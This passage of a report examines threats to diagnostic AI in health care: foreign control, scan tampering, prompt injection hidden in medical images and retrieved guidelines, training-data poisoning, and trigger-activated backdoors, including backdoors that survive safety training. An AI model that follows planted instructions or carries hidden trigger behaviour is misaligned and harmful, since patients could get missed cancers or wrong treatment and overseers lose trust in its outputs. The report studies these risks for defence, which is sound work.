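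A hospital that downloads a model has its own copy, which works without the supplier's permission. The supplier's government can still block later versions, and an old model gradually becomes less reliable as hospitals buy new scanners and new diseases appear. A faulty model is also hard to withdraw, because nobody can switch off all the downloaded copies centrally. If researchers found that the model missed a type of tumour, every hospital would have to hear about the fault and replace its own copy.

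Many of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which some governments distrust. If a hospital runs such a model on its own computers with no outside connection, it need not worry that China will switch the model off or read patients' records. The makers could still have built in hidden behaviour. A foreign model in the supplier's data centre carries the same risk, and the supplier can also change it after the hospital has tested it. The downloaded file stays the same, so testers can keep examining it.

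Contracts are more useful against suppliers than against governments. A clause requiring a year's notice could stop a company from leaving a market abruptly or suspending a hospital's account over a disputed bill, but it would not have delayed the Fable 5 order, which took effect at once. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest "vigorously" any government order to halt its European cloud operations, and to arrange for continuity if it lost (Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). That promise is useful, but hospitals could lose the service while the case was in court. Milward also told the British MPs about a version of Microsoft's cloud that can do some kinds of work while disconnected for a time.

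Microsoft's continuity plan includes backup copies of its code, kept in Switzerland, that European partners could use. For a diagnostic AI, the custodian holding the copy would need the model, its supporting software, instructions and every update. Someone would also need enough suitable computers to run the model and would have to rehearse switching to the copy. Suppliers may refuse, because the model is their most valuable property and a thief who got the copy could study it for weaknesses. Export law could also block the arrangement. An order like the one against Fable 5, which ended all foreign access, might forbid the supplier from sending the custodian further updates, or forbid the custodian from releasing the copy. A ministry would therefore want the supplier's government to approve the arrangement in advance, but a later government could revoke that approval.

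## Experiments in altering scans and records before the AI reads them

A diagnostic AI that works perfectly can still give a wrong answer if someone alters a patient's scan or records before the AI reads them. The attacker does not need to change the model or break into the supplier's computers. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, points out that such an attack leaves no trace in the AI system, so investigators would have to look for a break-in where the hospital stored the images. Even if they found one, they might not be able to tell whether the intruder had changed any scans or only copied them.

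In experiments, researchers have altered scans well enough to deceive both software and radiologists, and have made AI models overlook cancers by hiding instructions in images. A review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found very little evidence that AI-generated fakes, from false scans to impersonated doctors, have harmed patients.

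### How a scan reaches the doctor

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer assembles them into hundreds of cross-sections of the body. The scanner's workstation sends these over the hospital's network to a central archive. Radiologists open the scan from the archive, and a diagnostic AI can retrieve it from there too. Nearly all scanners and archives use the same file format, DICOM, so one hospital can read another's images.

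A scan file carries the patient's name, but usually nothing in it proves that the image is the one the scanner produced. The file format allows a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone changes the image afterwards. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues reported in *CT-GAN* (2019) that they had never seen an archive use these signatures, although some archive suppliers offered them.

They also found that hospitals seldom encrypted scans on their internal networks. A software company with more than 2,000 installations told them that encryption was "not common practice". Some older equipment could not handle it, and some hospitals thought it unnecessary because their archive had no direct connection to the internet, although the archive usually shares a network with computers that are connected. In a test that one hospital had authorised, the team intercepted a scan of a medical dummy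 on its way to the archive. These findings date from 2019, and some hospitals will have improved their security since.

### Adding and removing lung cancers

Mirsky and colleagues trained software to redraw a small part of a lung scan to blend in with the surrounding tissue. One version drew tumours in healthy lungs, and another replaced tumours with healthy-looking tissue. The team hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 complete CT scans. Without telling the radiologists, it had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. The team also gave the scans to a lung-cancer screening AI that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

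The radiologists read the unaltered scans correctly 59 times out of 60, so the alterations caused nearly all their errors. The team then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans.

| | Radiologists deceived, unwarned | Screening AI deceived | Radiologists deceived, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% | 87% |

Mirsky and colleagues write that the AI was fooled completely, but in their detailed results it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans. In those results, the unwarned radiologists' error rate for removed cancers was 90%, not 94%. The figures for warned radiologists come from only five scans of each kind, so they would represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings.

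The warning helped the radiologists detect added cancers much more than removed ones. A suspicious radiologist can examine a tumour for oddities, and one of the three recognised several fakes from a pattern, but a removed tumour leaves nothing that attracts attention. The warned radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes and had little confidence in their judgments.

Removing a cancer is probably also more dangerous than adding one. The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. A biopsy would find no cancer, but the patient would already have been badly frightened and had a needless procedure. Doctors don't normally order a biopsy after a clear scan, so a removed cancer could go unnoticed until the patient became ill.

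In 2019, altering a scan convincingly required specialised software. When the team instead pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, a radiologist recognised all ten as fakes. General-purpose image editors can now do similar work from a typed request. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten editing models to add or remove signs of disease in 60,000 chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. These were single images, however. A CT scan is harder to alter because its hundreds of cross-sections must be consistent with one another.

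Radiologists also have trouble recognising X-rays generated entirely by AI. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. Only 41% noticed the fakes without prompting. Once they knew that some images were fake, the radiologists classified 75% correctly on average, where guessing would have scored 50%. Experienced radiologists did no better than beginners. An invented X-ray is a cruder attack than an altered one, though, because it may not match the patient's earlier images.

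### Software that looks for altered scans

Software that alters images leaves faint statistical traces, and researchers have trained detectors to find them. In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) used three methods to make 8,577 altered lung images. They found that detectors trained on these images could recognise and locate the changes, even when the test images differed from the training images. In *HexMIL*, however, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), using the same collection, say that detectors still struggle with images from software they did not meet in training, though their own detector did better than earlier ones. They also note that one earlier method works well on added tumours but poorly on removed ones, where the new patch looks much like healthy tissue. Mirsky's radiologists also had difficulty detecting removed tumours.

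In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on fake scans from one program and tested it on fakes from that program and nine others. Its accuracy averaged 96%. Eight of the ten programs generate whole images. The other two add or remove tumours in real scans, which is closer to what an attacker would do, and on those the detector scored 90% and 91%. An older detector scored 98% on both but did barely better than chance on two of the other eight. A hospital cannot know which program an attacker will use, so it cannot choose the detector best suited to the attack.

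A detector could also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine scans, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a year in the worked example's country, which has a million readings a year. With that many false alarms, and perhaps no altered scans at all in most years, staff would soon learn to ignore the detector.

### Changes that only the AI sees

Mirsky's alterations would mislead anyone who looked at the scan. In some adversarial inputs, the attacker instead adjusts many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, in a pattern that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Kiener describes how such a change can make a model classify harmless tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence.

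Kiener calls these attacks extremely hard to detect. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, think an expert may catch them easily. The two views are compatible because a radiologist who can't see the change to the image can still notice the wrong answer, for example when the AI reports cancer in tissue that looks harmless. This protection disappears if nobody skilled looks at the image, or if the radiologist trusts the AI more than their own judgment.

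Zhou and colleagues tested changes that a radiologist might miss as well as the AI. They built a diagnostic model from the mammograms of 1,284 women at one American medical centre, and trained other software to add cancerous tissue to healthy images and remove it from cancerous ones. The model classified 363 of 438 test images correctly before they were altered. It misclassified the altered versions of 251 of those 363 images, or 69.1%.

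Removing cancer from an image deceived the model in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while adding it worked in 209 of 319 (65.5%). The overall average is closer to the second figure because most of the original images showed no cancer. Removing cancer, which can leave a sick patient untreated, also worked better than adding it against the warned radiologists in the CT experiment.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, and recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After all five had studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, two became clearly better at spotting fakes, but the least experienced became worse, and two made more mistakes about genuine images. This kind of training evidently cannot be a hospital's main defence.

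An attacker would need to be able to change the image after the scanner produced it and before the AI read it. They would also need enough similar images to train the altering software. To make invisible changes, an attacker usually needs a copy of the diagnostic model or a similar model to practise on. Hospitals do not normally publish the commercial models they buy, but an attacker could download an openly available model and hope that the same changes deceive both.

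There are several reasons to expect lower success in a real hospital:

- Zhou and colleagues tested a single model that they had built themselves, and it was not a strong one. It missed 30 of the 74 cancers before anyone altered them.
- They shrank the mammograms to less than a third of their original pixels, because the altering software was unstable at full size.
- A mammogram examination usually includes two views of each breast, and a convincing tumour has to appear in the right place in both. Radiologists may also compare the images with those from earlier years.
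- Hospital software often resizes or compresses images, which can destroy a pattern of tiny changes.

None of these obstacles is permanent. Image software has improved greatly since 2021, and an attacker inside the archive might also be able to alter the earlier images.

### Instructions hidden in images

General-purpose models that read both images and text are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into the scan or record and the model follows it as if the doctor had typed it. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the material it examines through the same channel and does not always keep the two apart. The attacker does not need to know how the model works internally.

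*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 18 images that each showed a confirmed cancer. The images included liver scans, photographs of skin cancer, views from inside the gut and slides of stained tissue. The researchers asked the models to describe the images with and without a planted instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it.

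| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the planted text was so faint or small that a person would probably overlook it. It still worked about as well as more visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the two Claude models. The team tried to defend the models by telling them to answer ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and by doing both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited, with the instruction to answer ethically cutting the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

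The models date from 2024. Even without an attack, they missed between a sixth and two-fifths of cancers that Clusmann and colleagues describe as visually highly suspicious, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. The sample of 18 images is also small. The results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often an attack would succeed now.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in somewhat newer models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, they tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a surgical needle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% of the time on clean clips and 50% of the time when misleading text stayed on the screen throughout. The other three models fell from between 65% and 74% to between 16% and 24%. Text that appeared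 only briefly reduced accuracy less.

Gemini 2.5 Pro held up much better than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 74% to 22%. Its answers sometimes included a warning that text on the video did not match the scene. These results do not show whether later models resist even better. Making a model reason step by step did not reliably help. In the bleeding test, it raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

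### Documents that the AI looks up

Many medical AI assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. OpenEvidence searches medical journals, and a hospital's own assistant might search its treatment guidelines or a patient's old notes. The software passes the most relevant extracts to the model along with the doctor's question. If someone has changed a drug dose in the guideline, the model may repeat the wrong dose while citing the guideline correctly. An extract could also contain a hidden instruction to the model.

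Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, mention manipulated retrieval among the known risks of medical assistants, but their own research was on what people worry about. Of 6,514 Reddit posts about security, privacy and trust in medical AI, they classed only 0.24%, or about 16, under the security of AI agents and their workflows. Users seem to give this kind of attack very little thought, though the number of posts doesn't measure how likely it is.

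Clinicians asked OpenEvidence about 271 million questions in thirty months, or about 9 million a month. If the service used one false extract for one question in 10,000, the extract could affect about 900 answers a month. Getting such an extract into a respected journal would be hard, since editors and reviewers would have to miss it. A hospital's guideline folder may have weaker protection, but fewer doctors depend on it.

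### One patient or a whole population

The same alteration can serve very different purposes, depending on where the attacker makes it.

| What the attacker alters | Who could get a wrong answer | Does concentration increase the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's scan or notes | that patient | hardly |
| One hospital's scan archive | every patient whose scans it holds | hardly |
| A gateway through which many hospitals send scans to the AI | every patient of those hospitals | yes |
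| A document collection that many doctors' assistants search | patients whose doctors' questions bring up the altered text | yes |

Altering a single scan suits an attack on one person. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a political candidate who withdraws from an election after an altered scan falsely shows cancer. A prominent patient would probably get a second scan, and the fake would fail unless the attacker altered that one too. Removing a real cancer from a scan would be safer for the attacker, but it works only if the target has one. Neither attack depends on how many diagnostic AIs the country uses, because a false scan can deceive any of them and the radiologist.

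Concentration matters much more when hospitals share a gateway or a document collection, because one break-in then reaches all of them. A hidden instruction that works on a model in one hospital will also probably work on the same model in another. Clusmann's results suggest that using several models gives only partial protection, because the planted instructions raised the share of missed cancers in every model tested, by 35 to 67 percentage points depending on the model.

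An attacker could also frighten a whole population by altering very few scans. Mirsky and colleagues describe a possible ransom scheme in which criminals change some of a hospital's scans and demand money to reveal which ones. The hospital would have to doubt every scan in its archive until it paid or checked them all. Criminals who had changed nothing could make the same demand, and a hospital without signed scans would struggle to prove they were lying.

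Altering many scans makes an attacker easier to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital makes 10,000 readings a year and finds 60 cancers, and that an attacker hides 5% of them. The loss of three cancers would be too small to notice against the ordinary yearly variation of about eight. If the attacker did this across the worked example's country, 300 of the expected 6,000 cancers would be missing, while chance alone would typically change the total by about 77. Statisticians with national figures could notice a drop that large, though not a single altered scan, if they had a good estimate of the normal number and nothing else, such as new scanners, had changed the total.

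## Experiments in corrupting a medical model during training

An attacker who corrupts the model needs to succeed only once, instead of altering the scans of every patient they want to harm. Researchers have corrupted medical language models in the laboratory with very small amounts of false text, and the models' scores on standard medical tests did not fall. No one has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a diagnostic AI in a working health service.

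### How a model learns and who can interfere

The numbers that make up a model, called weights, start out more or less random. To train a model on X-rays, a program shows it an image that a doctor has labelled, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times. A language model learns in much the same way, but it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the text itself supplies the right answer. The program does not check whether a label or a sentence is true. If most X-rays with a certain feature are labelled "healthy", the model learns to treat that feature as a sign of health.

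Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a hospital trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

Outsiders can corrupt a model by publishing false text where developers' software will collect it for training. A hospital employee can mislabel cases in the data that the hospital contributes. Someone inside the supplier has more options, because they can change the training program or edit the finished weights. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can edit weights too, by altering an openly available model and offering it for download. A hospital that downloads a model to escape foreign control therefore has to know where its copy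 came from.

Editing a model's weights can be very precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes how researchers changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false medical facts. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model repeated false ones in its answers while doing as well as before on other medical tasks. The attack requires access to the model file, which someone who can only publish web pages does not have.

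### False articles in the training text

The best-known medical experiment, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), simulated an attack by such an outsider. The team included Eric Oermann, who later led the comparison of OpenEvidence with general-purpose models. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

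The researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write false articles about them. They replaced some genuine text with these articles and trained new models on the result. Doctors who did not know which model had written an answer then judged whether it could harm a patient. TechSpot reports that when the false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the chosen subject, the models gave more harmful answers about that subject and about unrelated medical subjects.

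The team then reduced the amount of misinformation. In the smallest attack, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the study as saying that the attack led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

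The 4.8% increase in harmful answers reported at the smallest dose could be a relative increase or a rise of 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. If about 7% were also harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would mean roughly 3 more harmful answers in every 1,000, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean 48 more. The statistical evidence is also modest. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 26. The larger doses are better evidence that the attack works, and the smallest mainly suggests how little false text might be enough.

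Alber and colleagues estimated that attacking a model as large as LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They kept the false text at 0.001% of the total, so twenty times more training text would require twenty times more articles. They did not attack a commercial model, although a page from NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, says that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

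They also tried to repair the corrupted models by giving them better instructions and by training them further on examples of good answers, but neither helped. They warned that the same damage can occur without an attacker, because the web contains plenty of false medical advice and even respected databases hold papers that recommend outdated treatments. An investigator who found a harmful belief in a model might therefore be unable to tell whether someone had put it there deliberately.

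### Why medical exams did not reveal the damage

The corrupted models did as well as uncorrupted ones on all five standard medical tests the team used. Goh and colleagues explain that the older tests use closed, exam-style questions and mostly measure recall. A corrupted model can choose the right answer to such a question and still give harmful advice when asked to write freely.

The tests also cover so much medicine that damage to one topic hardly changes the total score. Suppose an exam has 500 questions, five of them about vaccines. If the corrupted model gets two more of those five wrong, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that scores about 90%, a different selection of 500 questions would typically change the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the fall.

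Commercial models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give bad advice about vaccines, drugs and medical tests, and its scores on medical exams stayed similar. Goh and colleagues expect that newer tests, in which a model works through a complicated case, will expose corrupted models more often. This is plausible because a model taught one false claim may contradict itself in a long answer, but they report no experiment that confirms it.

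### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with a separate program that checks what the model writes. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed link in the graph. If it finds none, it flags the statement as possibly harmful.

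The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The study's F1 score, which combines the two numbers, was 85.7%. According to NYU Langone, the program works with any language model and runs on ordinary computers.

In daily use, a larger share of the program's flags would probably be false alarms than in the test, much larger in fact, because most answers are harmless. If half of the statements in the test were harmful but only 7% are in a hospital, the program would flag about a quarter of all hospital statements, and three out of four flags would be false alarms.

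The check can also detect only false statements. If a corrupted model leaves lung cancer off a list of possible diagnoses, everything else on the list may be true. A database of facts cannot reveal that an image model has overlooked a tumour. These omissions matter more for diagnosis than false claims about vaccines.

### A few hundred documents and a trigger

Alber's false articles made the model worse for anyone who asked about the subject, which gives the victim many chances to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it has no effect until its trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600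 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. For this kind of backdoor, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

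Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and they fine-tuned two other models to obey harmful requests that those models would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

All of these behaviours are much simpler than a subtle diagnostic error. A model only has to recognise one phrase to start writing gibberish. A model that missed a cancer convincingly would have to recognise the disease in patients who look quite different from one another, offer a plausible alternative, defend it if the doctor asked a follow-up question, and still diagnose everyone else correctly. Souly and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

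Alber's assumption that the amount of false text has to grow with the training text may be closer to the truth for medical errors than Souly's fixed number. This is because thousands of correct descriptions in the training text contradict a false claim about the signs of lung cancer, whereas no clean document contains the trigger phrase, so the model can't learn a different response to it from the clean text.

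A backdoor also has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through three standard kinds of safety training, though the researchers had not planted those backdoors during pretraining. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own cases therefore cannot assume that this will remove a backdoor.

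### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Souly's results suggest that clean data does not dilute a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can even create one. The title is a joke about the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a request contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

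Surprisingly, lists of numbers can pass on a habit of speaking German. Earlier research found that this happens only between models that start from the same weights, so Clarke and colleagues also tried settings that do not require the same starting weights.

| Poisoned examples | What the trigger causes | Poisoned data alone | With clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| number lists from a German-speaking model | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
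| outdated names of birds | answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| answers that cheat on graded tasks | harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| handwritten digits with a white patch and the label "7" | other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The experiment with digits is the closest to medical imaging. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to one corner of the digits 0 to 4 and falsely labelled them 7. The model then misclassified those digits whenever they had the patch, with or without extra clean data. It misclassified patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s too, which had not been poisoned, but mostly when it had also been trained on clean copies of 0 to 4.

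In their explanation, clean data helps the model learn what the odd examples have in common. Imagine that one hospital's X-rays all carry a small mark and the false label "healthy". A model trained only on these images could link "healthy" either to the mark or to chest X-rays in general. If the training data also includes correctly labelled X-rays without the mark from other hospitals, the model learns to link "healthy" to the mark.

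Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. The share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>)),

where n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from the trigger). The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, which is near the 72% in the experiment. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 0.03.

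The formula cannot explain why one of the two language models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. Clarke and colleagues used small language models and data they had made themselves, relied almost entirely on fine-tuning, and ran no medical tests. In other researchers' experiments, clean data weakened the poison, so the effect is not a general rule.

As a precaution, a developer who receives scans from forty hospitals might train a small test model on each hospital's batch and reject any batch that makes the model behave strangely. A poisoned batch could pass this test and create a backdoor only after the developer combined it with the others.

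### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest supplier could go further and build a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this mathematically in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their main construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary model. The altered model gives whatever answer the supplier wants if an input carries a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to its details, and otherwise answers as the original would.

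A hospital that can only send inputs to the model and read its answers would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference. If one input in 2<sup>128</sup> carried a valid signature by chance, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to find one.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge such signatures efficiently. Nearly all cryptographers believe this is true of the best schemes, and banking and software updates already depend on it, but no one has proved it. The construction hides the backdoor only from testers who cannot look inside the model. An expert with the model's full description might notice the signature check.

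For some simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from an expert who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker follows the normal training method on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden applies to particular training methods and does not cover the large models now used to read scans or answer doctors' questions.

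The result does not extend to attackers who can only supply bad data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers from, say, 500 labelled examples, then a defender with 500 similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

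Those examples are hard for a defender to get. Kaneko assumes that they come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from the investigation of an attack, and a hospital that does not suspect a backdoor has none. The proof is useful mainly after the first discovery, because investigators could then work out the whole rule instead of blocking one trigger at a time. It does not cover the harder problem of a dishonest supplier, who can write a secret directly into the weights.

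### Scenarios for health care

These experiments mostly concern general language models. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 paper by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), applies such findings to hospitals. It draws on 41 earlier studies to construct eight attack scenarios, and states that none is a documented incident. Three of the scenarios concern operating-theatre schedules, organ allocation and the rationing of intensive care, and the other five could affect diagnosis.

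| Constructed scenario | Attacker | Estimated time to discovery | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| an X-ray model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients | an insider with access to the scan archive | 6–12 months | medium |
| a language model recommends the wrong drugs | an insider who can rate its answers | 6–12 months | medium |
| a tissue-slide model that several hospitals train together misclassifies rare cancers | someone at one of the hospitals | over a year | medium |
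| a supplier's model is corrupt at 50 to 200 institutions | a state group, an insider or a competitor | over a year | medium |
| invented patients give false histories to an AI that writes medical notes | an organised group | over a year, or never | low |

Abtahi and colleagues gave none of the eight scenarios "high" confidence, a rating they reserved for those directly supported by studies relevant to health care. The times to discovery are their estimates of how long routine monitoring or population statistics would take to reveal the problem. In the worked example, the hidden fault causes 50,000 wrong readings a year across the country, so a delay of 6 to 12 months would mean 25,000 to 50,000 of them. A hospital might find the fault much sooner than estimated if it regularly compared its AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses, or later if it never did.

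Abtahi and colleagues open with an example in which an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million, causing an X-ray model to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The number matches the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, but they taught language models to write gibberish, which is weak evidence of how many images it takes to hide one disease in one group of people. Abtahi and colleagues cite other experiments in which small numbers of samples corrupted medical imaging models, so the scenario is plausible even if the number is a guess.

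The scenario in which hospitals train a model together matters because the Australian roadmap recommends this method for protecting patients' privacy. Each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model's weights. No one can inspect another hospital's data, which protects patients but makes a dishonest contribution difficult to trace. Abtahi and colleagues similarly point out that privacy law can prevent investigators from comparing patients across hospitals to find a common pattern of errors.

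### What a covert attack would still need

Experiments have demonstrated several parts of a covert attack separately, usually on different models, but not the whole sequence.

| Step | Closest experiment | What remains undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| reach the data or the model | Alber and Souly put the false text into the training data themselves | getting it past the checks of a working supplier |
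| change medical answers | Alber's false articles and the edited weights | a chosen diagnostic error in chosen patients across a health service |
| keep overall accuracy high | unchanged scores on medical exams | unchanged results in a hospital's own audits |
| survive later training | backdoors that persisted through safety training | survival through a medical supplier's regular updates |
| escape doctors' notice | none of these studies | months of wrong answers in ordinary care |

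An attacker's ability to tamper with training data depends heavily on the kind of model. Anyone can try to corrupt a general language model by publishing a web page, although the developer may not collect the page or may filter it out. A model that reads mammograms learns from hospitals' own scans, which an outsider cannot easily supply. The likelier attackers there are an insider or a state that has broken into the supplier, as Russian hackers did to the Ukrainian accounting company in 2017. Someone with that much access may not need to poison the data, since they could replace the finished model. For tools that search documents before they answer, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) judges that hidden instructions in those documents are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

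Keeping the errors hidden also limits the harm they can do. One of the false articles NYU Langone describes said that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which any doctor would reject. The errors most likely to go unnoticed are those a competent colleague might make, such as calling a faint shadow harmless, and these affect only the minority of patients whose scans are hard to read.

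The attacker also cannot easily tell whether the attack is working. Alber and colleagues had doctors grade the answers and used an uncorrupted model for comparison. A foreign intelligence service would need patients' later diagnoses to know whether its change was causing missed cancers or had disappeared in the last update. Because months can pass between the publication of poisoned text and the release of a model trained on it, the attacker could hardly time the effect to a crisis.

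A backdoor avoids some of these problems because it does nothing until the attacker uses it. Clarke's experiments used a person's name as the trigger, which suggests how a state might try to harm one patient. A backdoor in the national system could affect the target's diagnosis at any hospital. The attacker would still have to plant it before knowing which version of the model the hospital would use, and would have only one chance to cause a wrong diagnosis.

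A state that wanted to stop diagnosis during a crisis could simply make the model produce gibberish, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents. The trigger would have to be something that began to appear in most doctors' requests. Doctors would notice immediately, and the supplier would return to an earlier version of the model, but that version would fail too if the supplier had trained it on the same poisoned text.

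## Whether doctors can take over: the Polish colonoscopy study

If a diagnostic AI stops working or starts giving wrong answers, patients depend on their doctors to notice and to work without it. A 2025 Polish study casts doubt on whether doctors can then work as well as they did before they had AI. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. There is stronger evidence that doctors often fail to notice wrong answers. In most experiments that deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, many followed it.

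### What happened at the Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them prevents some cancers. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor overlooks, so the rate doesn't measure the share they find. But if two doctors see similar patients, the one with the lower rate is probably missing more, and researchers have linked higher rates to fewer later cancers.

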